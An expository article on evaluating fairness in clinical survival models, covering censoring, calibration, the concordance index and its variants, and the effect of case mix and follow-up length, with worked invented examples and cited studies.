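# Fairness evaluation of clinical survival models: concordance, calibration and error by demographic group

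## Time-to-event predictions and what group fairness asks of them

A clinical survival model predicts how long a patient has until an event such as death, a stroke or a relapse, or the patient's chance of staying free of it up to each point in time. Doctors and health programs use these predictions to decide who gets scarce care first. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, give the example of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which helps clinics choose which patients should see a kidney specialist soonest. If such a model underestimates risk in one demographic group, members of that group wait behind people who need the care less. Researchers check for this kind of failure by comparing how well the model works for patients grouped by age, sex, race or other characteristics. They measure performance in several ways, and the results often conflict.

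### Six patients and a model

In this invented example, a clinic follows six patients with heart failure for five years after diagnosis, and the event is death. The last two columns show a model's predictions.

| Patient | Age | Earlier heart attack | Follow-up | Relative hazard | Predicted five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | over 70 | yes | died at year 1 | 4 | 87% |
| B | over 70 | no | moved away at year 2, alive | 2 | 64% |
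| C | over 70 | no | died at year 3 | 2 | 64% |
| D | under 70 | yes | died at year 4 | 2 | 64% |
| E | under 70 | no | alive at year 5 | 1 | 40% |
| F | under 70 | no | alive at year 5 | 1 | 40% |

The clinic knows the event times of A, C and D. Patients B, E and F are censored, meaning their follow-up ended before the event. The data give only a lower limit on their event times, two years for B and five for E and F. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, warns against discarding censored patients, who may have traits that delay or prevent the event.

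The survival function, S(t), is the probability of remaining event-free beyond time t. B makes it hard to estimate. If the clinic leaves B out, 3 of 5 patients survive beyond year 3, or 60%. If it counts B as a survivor, the figure is 4 of 6, or 67%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate includes B only while B was under observation. At each death, it takes the share of patients still under observation who survive past that time, and it multiplies these shares together. All six patients are under observation when A dies, and 5/6 of them survive past year 1. Four remain when C dies, and 3/4 of them survive past year 3. Estimated survival beyond year 3 is therefore 5/6 × 3/4 = 62.5%, and it drops to about 42% after D's death. This curve describes the six patients as a whole. Predicting an individual's survival requires a model that uses that person's characteristics.

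Most such models work through the hazard, which is the rate of events at a given moment among people who have not yet had one. Formally, with T for the event time, it is the limit of P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt as Δt shrinks to zero. The Cox proportional hazards model, the most widely used survival model, has the form

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(βᵀx).

Here h₀ is a baseline hazard that all patients share, and exp(βᵀx) is a multiplier that depends on the patient's characteristics x and the fitted weights β. In the table, being over 70 doubles the hazard and so does an earlier heart attack, so patient A has a multiplier of 4. The model is called "proportional" because the multiplier doesn't change over time.

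The multiplier is a risk score that ranks patients but does not, on its own, give their probability of dying. Calculating an absolute risk at a fixed horizon also requires the baseline survival S₀(t), which gives S(t | x) = S₀(t) raised to the power exp(βᵀx). With a baseline five-year survival of 0.60, E and F have a risk of 40%, B, C and D have 1 − 0.60² = 64%, and A has 1 − 0.60⁴ = 87%. With a baseline of 0.90, the order would be the same but the risks would be 10%, 19% and 34%. The order is enough for managing a waiting list, but a doctor weighing a drug's side effects against its benefit needs the percentage.

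Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the concordance index, or C-index, which is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient with the earlier event had the higher risk score. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event frequencies. The six predictions average 60% and the Kaplan-Meier estimate of five-year mortality is 58%, so the model passes a crude calibration check. With the 0.90 baseline, the predictions would average 19% and the model would fail badly, although its discrimination would not change. Measures of overall error depend on both discrimination and calibration. The best known is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of an event by a given time and the observed outcome at that time.

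### Standing in for patients who left

Many of these measures need an outcome for every patient, but a patient like B has none recorded. Inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) compensates by giving extra weight to the patients who stayed. For example, of three similar patients, one leaves the study in year 1, one dies in year 3, and one is alive at year 5. The chance of remaining under observation past year 1 was 2/3, so the two who remained each get a weight of 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5 and the patient who left gets zero. Weighted mortality is 1.5 out of 3, or 50%, whereas counting the patient who left as a survivor would give 33%.

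The same arithmetic on the heart-failure cohort reproduces the Kaplan-Meier figure. Patient A died before anyone left and keeps a weight of 1. Four of the five patients under observation at year 2 remained, so C, D, E and F each get a weight of 5/4, or 1.25. Three of those four lived beyond year 3, so the weighted share alive is 3.75 out of 6, or 62.5%.

All of this assumes, as Plečko (2026) states in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, that event time and censoring time are independent given the patient's group and other recorded characteristics. The data cannot confirm this assumption. If B moved away to be near family because death was close, C and D are poor stand-ins for B. The chance of staying under observation may also differ between groups, in which case a common weight fits neither.

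### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most definitions of group fairness fall under three criteria, each of which relates the model's score, the patient's group and the outcome. *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis* (Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2022) extends these criteria to survival models.

Independence requires that the score not depend on the group, so patients over and under 70 should receive the same spread of scores. Separation requires this only among patients with the same outcome, so those who will die in year 3 should have a similar spread of scores whatever their age. Sufficiency requires that the outcome not depend on the group among patients with the same score, so a predicted risk of 64% should correspond to 64 deaths per 100 patients in both age groups.

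Comparing average predictions between groups is the survival measure that corresponds to independence. Calibration within each group corresponds to sufficiency, as Wang and colleagues note. Sonabend and colleagues class the C-index as a measure of separation because it checks scores against the true order of events, but this match is loose. If the predicted hazard of everyone over 70 were multiplied by ten, the ranking among the over-70s would not change, and neither would their C-index. Yet an older patient would now have a far higher score than a younger one who will die at the same time, which violates separation. The Brier score fits none of the three criteria because it mixes ranking with calibration.

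A model can rarely satisfy independence, separation and calibration all at once. Suppose half of the over-70s die within five years and a fifth of the under-70s do. If the model is calibrated in both groups, its average prediction must be 50% for the older patients and 20% for the younger, so independence fails. Separation would require the patients who die to have the same average prediction in both groups, say 70%. The survivors must then average 30% in the older group (0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50) and 7.5% in the younger (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 20). Separation fails too, because it also requires the survivors' averages to match.

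Let p be a group's event rate, a the average prediction among those who have the event, and b the average among those who do not. Calibration requires pa + (1 − p)b = p, which rearranges to b = (1 − a) · p/(1 − p). If p differs between two groups, a and b can both match across them only when a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that, for yes/no outcomes, calibration within groups and equal average scores for each outcome are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the event rates are equal. It also proves that nearly meeting all these conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal event rates.

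The theorem applies to a survival model at any fixed horizon, with "dead by year five" as the outcome. A model can still have equal C-indices across groups and good calibration, because equal C-indices are a weaker condition than separation. For example, when follow-up is complete, a model can have identical C-indices and perfect calibration in two groups with the same spread of hazard multipliers but different baseline hazards.

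When the criteria conflict, Wang and colleagues choose separation for rationing care, arguing that patients with similar need should have a similar chance of priority. They add that a model can be perfectly calibrated yet rank patients in entirely the wrong order. This is true only of the weakest form of calibration, where total predicted events match total observed events. If each predicted risk matches the event rate among the patients who receive it, patients with higher predicted risks do have higher event rates. Their point about rationing still holds, because a model that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated but can't prioritize patients on a waiting list.

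### Why yes/no measures do not carry over

Most fairness tools assume a yes/no outcome. *Fairmetrics* (2025), for instance, presents an R package for yes/no classification with a protected attribute that takes two values. To use such a package unchanged on survival data, one would have to pick a horizon and classify everyone as dead or alive at that point.

The first problem is censoring, which, as Zhang and Weiss (2022) point out in *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship*, hides the label that the standard fairness definitions depend on. Nobody knows whether B was alive at year 5. If B is excluded, every patient over 70 died; if B is counted as a survivor, two thirds of them did. A third of the under-70s died, so the mortality gap between the age groups is either 67 or 33 percentage points, depending on how one patient is counted. The problem is worse when one group leaves follow-up earlier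 than another, because more of the missing labels are then in that group.

A survival model also predicts a whole curve for each patient, as Sonabend and colleagues stress, while a yes/no measure uses only one value per patient. Such a measure can't show whether predictions for two groups are well calibrated at one year but badly calibrated at five, or whether the errors change sign in between.

The choice of horizon then matters more than it should. At three and a half years, nobody under 70 in the cohort has died, so the rate at which the model misses deaths in that group is undefined. At five years, the rate is defined but depends entirely on D. Sonabend and colleagues accept a fixed horizon only where it coincides with the time at which doctors act on the prediction, and they think it generally doesn't. That seems too strict for tools built around a set horizon, such as ten-year cardiovascular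 risk, but the objection holds for a waiting list with no natural end date.

### The first measures made for survival models

In *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models*, Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020) proposed what they believed were the first fairness definitions specific to survival models. They were concerned with how Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, allocates home-care places, which far more people want than receive. In October 2019, Maryland's health department had begun to order its waiting list for these places by predicted time to nursing-home admission instead of time already spent waiting.

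Keya and colleagues' three fairness measures all use the Cox multiplier exp(βᵀx). The group measure is the largest gap between any one group's average multiplier and the average for everybody. In the heart-failure cohort, the over-70s average 2.67, the under-70s 1.33 and all six patients 2, so the gap is 0.67. The intersectional measure is the largest difference in the logarithm of the average multiplier between any two subgroups, such as men over 65 and women under 65. The individual measure adds up, over all pairs of patients, the amount by which the difference between their multipliers exceeds the distance between their characteristics. Keya and colleagues add one of these measures as a penalty when fitting the Cox model, and pick the penalty strength that gives the fairest result while lowering the C-index on held-out development data by at most 5%.

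They tested this on 7,874 patients from a study of a blood protein and mortality, grouped by whether they were above or below age 65. On the test data, the ordinary Cox model had a group gap of 3.00 and a C-index of 0.803. With the group penalty, the gap fell to 0.29 and the C-index to 0.777. The gap fell sharply with little loss of accuracy, but some of that fall is probably an effect of scale. Replacing each multiplier in the six-patient cohort with its square root reduces the gap from 0.67 to 0.24 without changing the order of the patients. The penalty for individual fairness, which ignores groups, reduced the group gap in the blood-protein data even further, to 0.15, and general shrinkage of this kind would explain that.

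More seriously, the measures ignore outcomes, so shuffling the death dates in the test data would change none of them. Suppose that being over 70 doubles the hazard of death and that the multipliers in the cohort are exactly right. The model still has a gap of 0.67, while a model that gives all six patients a multiplier of 2 has a gap of zero but distinguishes nobody. This is the main criticism Hu and Chen (2024) make in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They argue that similar predictions for old and young make little medical sense because age predicts most health outcomes, and they would ask for similar accuracy instead. Sonabend and colleagues object more narrowly that the measures suit only linear predictors such as the Cox model's. Keya and colleagues do expect their method to extend to neural-network versions of the Cox model, but many other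 survival models have no single multiplier to average.

Requiring equal average predictions is easier to justify when the recorded outcome is itself suspect. Admission to a nursing home depends on money, family and the supply of beds as well as on need, so a waiting list based on perfect predictions of admission would reproduce those inequalities. Keya and colleagues similarly argue that bias pervades the data used to train such models. But their measures cannot distinguish a gap caused by unequal access from one caused by unequal illness. According to Plečko, no purely statistical measure can, even with unlimited data. His method takes the difference between two groups' survival curves at each point in time and splits it into parts using an assumed causal diagram. For deaths after admission to intensive care, one part is the direct effect of race, another is the effect through how ill patients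 are on arrival, and the rest reflects associated differences such as age and socioeconomic status.

Later proposals again took observed outcomes into account. Zhang and Weiss criticize the earlier measures for ignoring censoring information and propose "concordance imparity" instead. For each group, they compute the share of comparable pairs involving its members that the model orders correctly. They then report the largest difference in this share between groups. The measure does not penalize a model merely for assigning higher average risk to people over 70 when they do die sooner.

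## The concordance index calculated within one group

Within-group concordance, unlike concordance imparity, uses only pairs in which both patients belong to the group, so it measures how well the model ranks the group's members against one another. In the heart-failure cohort, ten pairs are comparable, but only four match patients from the same age group: A with B, A with C, D with E, and D with F. The model orders all four correctly, so both age groups have a C-index of 1.0, each calculated from two pairs.

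### Counting pairs by hand

These five patients all belong to one group.

| Patient | Follow-up (years) | Outcome | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | event | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | censored | 0.3 |
| 3 | 5 | event | 0.4 |
| 4 | 7 | event | 0.6 |
| 5 | 9 | censored | 0.2 |

Five patients make ten pairs. A pair is comparable if the patient with the shorter follow-up had the event, because the other patient must then have had it later or not at all. Patient 1 had the event first and forms four comparable pairs, one with each of the others. Patient 3 forms two more, with patients 4 and 5, and patient 4 forms one with patient 5. Patient 2 left at year 4, so nobody knows whether that patient's event came before or after those of patients 3, 4 and 5. The index excludes those three pairs, which leaves seven.

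Patient 1 has the highest score, so all four of that patient's pairs are concordant. Patients 3 and 4 both have higher scores than patient 5, so those two pairs are also concordant. The only discordant pair is patients 3 and 4, because patient 3 had the event first but has the lower score. The C-index is therefore 6/7, or 0.857.

In symbols, let tᵢ be patient i's follow-up time and rᵢ the risk score, and let δᵢ equal 1 if the patient had the event. With N comparable pairs, Harrell's C-index, which bears the name of the statistician Frank Harrell, is

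C = (1/N) · Σ over i with δᵢ = 1 · Σ over j with tⱼ > tᵢ · [1(rᵢ > rⱼ) + ½ · 1(rᵢ = rⱼ)].

Here 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term gives half a point for a tied score, as *Weighted Cox regression for the prediction of heterogeneous patient subgroups* (2020) also does. If patient 4 had scored 0.4, the same as patient 3, the C-index would be 6.5/7, or 0.929. A program that dropped the tied pair would report a perfect 6/6, so the rule matters when a model sorts patients into a few broad risk classes. Tied event times also need a rule, and *Optimal survival trees ensemble* (2020) discards those pairs.

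A model that gives everyone the same score has a C-index of 0.5, and one that ranks everyone backwards has a C-index of 0. The C-index is closely related to Kendall's τ, a standard rank correlation, according to scikit-survival's *Evaluating Survival Models*. Censoring determines which pairs are comparable, so Harrell's version also depends on how long follow-up lasts. Uno's C reduces this dependence by reweighting the pairs.

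### Models whose predicted curves cross

A Cox model gives each patient a single risk score because its survival curves never cross, so a patient with a higher multiplier has lower predicted survival at every time. Many other models predict curves that do cross. Suppose patient X is about to have a risky operation and patient Y is taking drugs for the same disease. The model predicts that X has an 80% chance of surviving one year and a 75% chance of surviving five, while Y's chances are 95% and 50%. X is therefore at higher predicted risk of dying within one year, but Y is at higher predicted risk of dying within five.

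The usual time-dependent C-index compares two patients' predicted survival probabilities at the time of the earlier event. If X dies at year 1 and Y is still alive, the pair is concordant, because X's predicted survival, 80%, is lower than Y's, 95%. If X dies at year 4 and Y is still alive, the pair is discordant, because the predictions are then about 76% for X and 59% for Y, assuming constant hazards after the first year.

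Gandy and Matcham (2022), in *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk*, show that existing indices for such models are not proper, meaning that the true model does not always get the highest value. In the example of X and Y, Y's hazard is about ten times X's after the first year, so if one of them dies at year 2, it is very probably Y. But X's predicted survival at year 2 is still slightly lower (79% against 81%), so the index counts Y's death as a ranking error even if both curves are exactly right. Comparing hazards at the time of the event avoids this, because the patient with the higher hazard is more likely to have the event then.

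*A Statistical Learning Take on the Concordance Index for Survival Analysis* (2023) classifies survival models by whether a best risk ordering exists, and for one class it does not. For example, one type of patient might die at year 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second at year 1, 6 or 8, and a third at year 3, 5 or 7. The first type outlives the second, the second outlives the third, and the third outlives the first, each in five of the nine possible combinations, so any fixed ranking gets at least one of these comparisons backwards. If crossing survival curves are more common in one demographic group, for instance because its members have surgery more often, the choice of index can change the gap in concordance between groups.

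### What a ranking leaves out

The C-index does not change if the order of the predictions stays the same, as with the two baselines in the heart-failure example. Squaring all five risk scores, for instance, leaves it at 0.857. *Subgroup Discovery with the Cox Model* (2025) makes a related objection, that the C-index penalizes a wrong prediction made with 51% confidence as much as one made with 99%. Patients 3 and 4 count as one wrongly ordered pair whether patient 4's score is 0.41 or 0.89.

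The C-index measures only ranking, so a model could halve every predicted risk in one group without changing that group's C-index, and some members would fall below a treatment threshold they should have reached. Simon, Pérez-Galarce and van de Klundert (2025), in *Equitable Discrimination in Survival Prediction*, still prioritise ranking. They argue that developers can recalibrate a poorly calibrated model but cannot so readily fix one that ranks patients badly, and that ranking matters most when patients compete for scarce care. The argument is reasonable for a waiting list, although even there a group whose risks are all underestimated will lose places to other groups. It is weaker for treatment decisions, because patients benefit only if someone recalibrates the model, and does so separately for each group where the errors differ.

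### Predicting risk at a fixed horizon

Many clinical models predict the risk of an event within a set time t, such as ten years. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2018), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, argue that the C-index is the wrong measure for these models even if ranking is all that matters, because it scores the order in which events happen rather than whether they happen by time t. They require that a measure never score any function of the patient's characteristics higher than the true t-year risk, and they construct a case in which the C-index does so.

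In the paper's example, a single marker determines how widely event times spread around time 1. For some patients, events cluster tightly around time 1. For others, many events happen almost immediately and many happen very late. Whatever the marker, every patient has a 63% risk of the event by time 1, the model's prediction horizon, so the true risk has a C-index of 50%. A Cox model that ranks patients by the marker gets 61.9%, because a patient with widely spread event times usually has the event before a patient with clustered ones. Up to 63% of patients with widely spread times have the event before the clustered events begin. The marker therefore helps predict which of two patients will have the event first, but not who will have it by time 1.

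Blanche and colleagues recommend the time-dependent area under the curve (AUC) instead. It is the probability that a patient who has the event by time t has a higher score than a patient who is still event-free at t, with half credit for ties. In the five-patient example with a six-year horizon, patients 1 and 3 have had the event, patients 4 and 5 have not, and patient 2's status is unknown. If we ignore the weighting that would correct for this unknown status, three of the four remaining pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC leaves out the pair of patients 1 and 3, which the C-index counts, because both had the event within six years. In the constructed example, the AUC is 50% for both the Cox model and the true risk.

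The two measures can differ widely in real data. For five-year predictions in a liver-disease data set, Blanche and colleagues estimated an AUC of 0.892 and a censoring-weighted C-index of 0.771 over the full 13 years of follow-up. They prove that the C-index is safe to use if the ranking of patients by hazard stays the same throughout follow-up, as it does when a Cox model is true. Their counterexample is extreme, and they do not estimate how often the index would favor the worse of two real models. They accept the C-index when the aim is to predict the order of events. But for a ten-year cardiovascular score, the AUC at ten years is the better choice because it requires no assumption about hazards. The AUC also measures only ranking, so halving every predicted risk in a group doesn't change it either.

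### A narrow age band

Even a perfectly correct model may have a low C-index in a group whose members have similar risks. The reason lies in a formula that Simon and colleagues derive for proportional hazards. If two patients have multipliers hᵢ and hⱼ, patient i has the event first with probability

hᵢ / (hᵢ + hⱼ).

While both remain event-free, the odds that the next event is i's are always hᵢ to hⱼ.

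Suppose the hazard of death depends only on age, doubling every ten years, and the model predicts it exactly. If two patients are 20 years apart in age, the older has four times the hazard and an 80% chance of dying first. If they are two years apart, the older has 1.15 times the hazard and a 53% chance of dying first. With complete follow-up, the expected C-index is the average of these probabilities over all pairs. It is 0.70 in a group spread evenly between ages 50 and 90, and 0.56 in a group spread evenly between 65 and 75. No model can have a higher expected C-index in either group, because the remaining variation in who dies first is random.

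Simon and colleagues note that some researchers want a C-index of at least 0.7 before they will use a model. The perfect model for the 50-to-90 group would score 0.698, just below this threshold. A narrow range can result simply from how a study recruited its patients. White and Rapsomaniki address this problem in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* for characteristics whose distribution the study controls.

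The low concordance index in the narrow group matters to patients even though it does not reflect a flaw in the model. If a clinic uses the model to ration care among people aged 65 to 75, the ranking is only slightly better than chance.

Case mix can also hide a real fault in the model. In the table's third group, each decade of age raises the hazard by only 41%, but the model still assumes that the hazard doubles. The fourth column gives the C-index expected if the model were correct.

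| Group | Ages | True effect of ten years | Expected if model correct | Actual C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50–90 | hazard doubles | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 65–75 | hazard doubles | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 50–90 | hazard rises 41% | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The model's predictions are exactly right for group 2 and exaggerate the effect of age for group 3, yet the last column alone would suggest that the model serves group 2 worst. If group 2 covered ages 60 to 80 instead, groups 2 and 3 would both have a C-index of 0.61, and comparing them would not reveal the fault. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* found this pattern in a statistical test for differences in the C-statistic between populations. The test wrongly signaled a difference when only case mix had changed, and it missed a real one when weaker predictor effects coincided with a more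 varied population.

### Model-based concordance

Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues, in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, introduced model-based concordance, which separates the two causes. It is the C-index one would expect if outcomes followed the model exactly. For a Cox model, one takes each pair of patients, divides the larger multiplier by the sum of the two, and averages over all pairs. The fourth column of the table was calculated this way. The calculation uses the patients' characteristics and the model's coefficients but no outcomes, so a difference between two groups can come only from case mix.

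Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, account for the observed outcomes by regressing them on the model's linear predictor, βᵀx in the Cox formula. A slope of 1 means the coefficients are right on average, and a slope below 1 means the predictors are more weakly associated with the outcome than the model assumes. They then multiply the linear predictor by this slope and repeat the calculation to get the calibrated model-based concordance. In group 3 the slope is 0.5, and the measure falls from 0.70 to 0.61. In group 2 the slope is 1, so it stays at 0.56.

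They applied this to deaths after traumatic brain injury, a yes/no outcome. They fitted a model to 1,716 patients in 19 European centers, using age, motor response and pupil reaction, and tested it on 3,135 patients in 36 centers elsewhere. The expected concordance was 0.85 in the European data and 0.83 in the other centers with the same coefficients, so case mix accounts for a drop of about 0.02. After recalibration it fell another 0.05, to 0.78, because the predictors had weaker effects (a slope of 0.90) and the death rate was much higher than the model predicted.

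The calibrated version also varies less in small groups than the ordinary C-index. In simulations with 40 centers of 200 patients each, the root mean squared error was 0.028 for the calibrated measure and 0.047 for the C-index. The improvement came from pulling each center's estimate toward the overall average, so the calibrated measure was on average 0.051 too high in the center with the lowest true concordance, 0.664. In a fairness audit, overestimating concordance for the worst-served group may hide the gap the audit is meant to find. With only a few large demographic groups, estimating each slope separately avoids this problem.

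A more basic limitation is that model-based concordance reflects the spread of predicted risk, which may be narrower than the spread of true risk. Suppose smoking strongly affects survival in the 65-to-75 group but the model ignores it. The model-based concordance would still be 0.56, and the gap between this group and the wider one would look like a harmless difference in case mix, even though a model that included smoking could rank these patients much better. The method can therefore detect coefficients that fit one group badly, but not whether the model has the right predictors for that group.

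Another approach is to reweight one group's patients to match the characteristics of a target population, then compare the C-indices. In simulations by de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, this gave unbiased results only when the weighting model allowed for non-linear effects and every type of patient in the target population could also occur in the group. The example here fails the second condition, because no weighting of patients aged 65 to 75 can represent someone aged 85.

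### An upper bound for kidney transplants

Simon and colleagues tried to estimate the highest C-index achievable in practice. They used US registry data on adults who received a first kidney from a deceased donor, and analyzed each year's transplants from 2002 to 2009 separately. The event was failure of the transplanted kidney, and they censored patients who died before it failed. A Cox model using standard donor, patient and tissue-matching characteristics had a C-index between 0.61 and 0.63 when follow-up stopped at ten years. The estimated upper bound was about 0.75, ranging from 0.74 to 0.78 across the years. By this estimate, a model with a C-index of 0.61 achieves 44% of the possible improvement over random ranking ((0.61 − 0.5) / (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.44).

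They then compared the four largest ethnic groups, with follow-up to the end of 2019. The table shows their results averaged over the eight transplant years. Because unequal group sizes might explain the gaps, they repeated the analysis after randomly removing patients from the larger groups until all four were the same size.

| Recipients | C-index | Estimated upper bound | C-index, equal-sized groups |
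|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.627 | 0.787 | 0.644 |
| Black | 0.600 | 0.785 | 0.612 |
| Hispanic/Latino | 0.618 | 0.786 | 0.630 |
| White | 0.625 | 0.785 | 0.634 |

Black recipients had the lowest C-index in all eight years, and in seven of the eight when the groups were equal in size. Because the upper bounds hardly differ between groups, Simon and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias in the model and warn that using it to allocate kidneys could disadvantage Black patients.

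The upper bound cannot support that inference. Its calculation gives each patient the multiplier that makes the kidney's expected survival equal to the observed time, so it treats chance differences in survival as differences in risk. Suppose that all patients have the same constant hazard and that follow-up is complete. No model can then be expected to score above 0.5. But if one kidney lasts 12 years and another lasts 4, the method gives the second patient three times the hazard of the first and treats the order of their events as 75% predictable. Averaged over all pairs, the bound is also exactly 0.75. The bound depends on how long the kidneys lasted, not on how predictable those times were, so groups with very different case mix could have the same bound.

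The C-indices in the table also include every comparable pair with at least one member of the group, not just pairs within it, so a group whose average risk differs from the others' is easier to rank, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. The narrow confidence intervals reflect only 30 random re-splits of the same patients. Still, the same group came last in eight separate yearly cohorts, which is hard to attribute to chance. The cause could be predictors that work less well for Black recipients, or predicted risks that lie closer together in that group. Computing model-based concordance and the calibration slope within each group would help distinguish these explanations.

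## Groups followed for different lengths of time

Two groups can have different C-indices just because one was followed for longer. Nearly everyone is under observation early in a study, so early events form many comparable pairs. Later events form fewer because some patients have left. If patients in one group leave sooner, that group's C-index mostly measures how well the model ranks early events.

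In this invented example, groups P and Q have 100 patients each. In both groups, 20 patients die in the first two years, and a quarter of the other 80 die by year 5. The model orders 90% of pairs of patients correctly if the first death comes before year 2, and 60% if it comes later. The clinic follows everyone in P for five years. In Q, 40 of the 80 survivors change insurer at year 2 and drop out of the data. The 40 who stay are typical of the 80.

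P has 1,790 early pairs and 1,390 late pairs, so its C-index is (1,611 + 834) / 3,180 = 0.769. Q has the same 1,790 early pairs, but the 40 patients who stay form only 345 late pairs, so its C-index is (1,611 + 207) / 2,135 = 0.852. The model seems to work better for Q by 8 percentage points, although it is equally good in both groups. If late deaths were easier to rank than early ones, the model would seem to work worse for Q.

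Concordance imparity has the same weakness, because Zhang and Weiss count comparable pairs without weighting them. Comparing two models on the same patients rarely cancels out the distortion, which depends on how each model orders patients relative to their censoring times, according to *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026).

### Uno's C-index and the truncation time

Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009), in *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy Of Risk Prediction Procedures*, define a target that does not depend on censoring:

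C(τ) = P(rᵢ > rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, Tᵢ < τ).

T is the true event time and τ is the truncation time, after which first events no longer count. To estimate C(τ), let G(t) be the probability of remaining under observation beyond time t. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates it if one treats leaving as the event. Each comparable pair with its first event before τ then gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 / G(tᵢ)²,

and Uno's C-index is the total weight of the correctly ordered pairs divided by the total weight of all these pairs. The square is there because a pair is usable only if both patients are still under observation at the first event. In Q, each patient has a 1/2 chance of staying past year 2, so a late pair has a 1/4 chance of being usable and gets a weight of 4. The 345 late pairs then count as 1,380, and Q's C-index is 0.769, the same as P's.

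Without truncation, G(t) can approach zero late in the study, and a handful of pairs can dominate the result. The truncation time τ also determines what the index measures. In both groups, C(τ) is 0.900 for τ = 2 years and 0.769 for τ = 5 years. If everyone in Q had left at year 2, an analyst who used each group's full follow-up would compare 0.900 with 0.769 and report a gap that comes entirely from the choice of τ. All groups therefore need the same τ, and every group must still have patients under observation at that time.

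Software defaults can easily break this rule. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, found that two common packages, scikit-survival in Python and survival in R, do not truncate by default. The R package pec truncates by default at the last observed event, so running it separately on each group would usually give each group its own τ.

The best choice of τ depends on the data. *Concordance for prognostic models with competing risks* (Wolbers, Blanche and colleagues, 2014) recommends checking the estimated probability of remaining under observation at each candidate τ, and suggests comparing results at several values. Among older women in Rotterdam, the concordance of a heart-disease model decreased slightly as τ increased from 2.5 to 10 years, perhaps because earlier events are easier to predict.

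### Pooled weights and weights for each group

Uno and colleagues estimate G from the whole sample, which assumes that censoring is independent of both event time and the patient's characteristics, including group. The assumption does not hold for groups P and Q. At year 2, 160 patients across the two groups are under observation and 40 leave, so the pooled G is 3/4 and every late pair gets a weight of 1.78.

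| Weights | C-index in P | C-index in Q | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Harrell) | 0.769 | 0.852 | 0.083 |
| Pooled | 0.726 | 0.823 | 0.097 |
| Estimated within each group | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0 |

The pooled weights widen the gap. Group P lost nobody to follow-up, so its late pairs needed no extra weight, while group Q's late pairs needed a weight of 4.

Wang and colleagues estimate G separately in each group and weight a pair with one patient from group a and one from group b by 1 / (Gₐ · G_b). The method assumes that within each group, censoring is independent of event time and risk score. This assumption fails if the sickest patients in Q are the ones who leave.

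An alternative is to predict each patient's chance of staying from their characteristics, as Gerds, Kattan and colleagues do in *Estimating a time-dependent concordance index for survival prediction models*. Such weights require censoring to be independent of the outcome given those characteristics. Every type of patient must also have some chance of staying to the horizon, and the model of who stays must be correct, according to Farahmand, Lopez-Mendez and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models*.

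Farahmand and colleagues simulated a population in which high-risk patients tended to leave follow-up early. They measured net benefit, which rises when a model leads to treatment for patients who would have the event and falls when it leads to treatment for those who would not. At treatment thresholds of up to 50% risk, the usual methods, which ignore patient characteristics, underestimated net benefit by up to 29%. Estimates using weights from a correct model of censoring were within 4% of the true value. In a breast cancer trial, switching to such weights changed which strategy appeared best at some thresholds, from using the prediction model to treating everyone.

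A cautious way to check all these assumptions is to compute the results under the best and worst possible outcomes for censored patients. *Fair Decision-making Under Uncertainty* (2023) does this for fairness scores. In Q, five-year mortality could be anywhere from 30%, if all 40 patients who left survived, to 70%, if they all died. This range is too wide to settle much, but it shows how much the 40% estimate depends on assuming that the patients who left resemble those who stayed.

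### When few patients remain

Group-specific weights are less stable because they are estimated from fewer patients. If 60% of the pooled sample remains under observation at some late time, a pair whose first event happens then has a weight of 2.8. In a small group where only 10% remain, the weight is 100, so one misordered pair counts as much as a hundred correctly ordered early pairs. If one of five remaining patients leaves, G falls by a fifth and the weight of every later pair rises by 56%.

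Large samples have this problem too. Uno and colleagues followed 3,087 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, most of them for between 10 and 13 years. With τ at 8, 10 or 12 years, the weighted index was close to Harrell's value of 0.75. At 14 years, its standard error was much larger than Harrell's.

A more detailed censoring model can make the estimate less accurate. In one of Wolbers and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 patients, censoring depended on the same marker that predicted the event, and 75% of the follow-up times that ended before τ were censored. The unweighted index was 5.0 points too high on average. Pooled Kaplan-Meier weights almost eliminated this bias and gave a root mean squared error of 3.8 points. Weights based on the marker gave a root mean squared error of 7.5 points, even though they came from the correct type of model.

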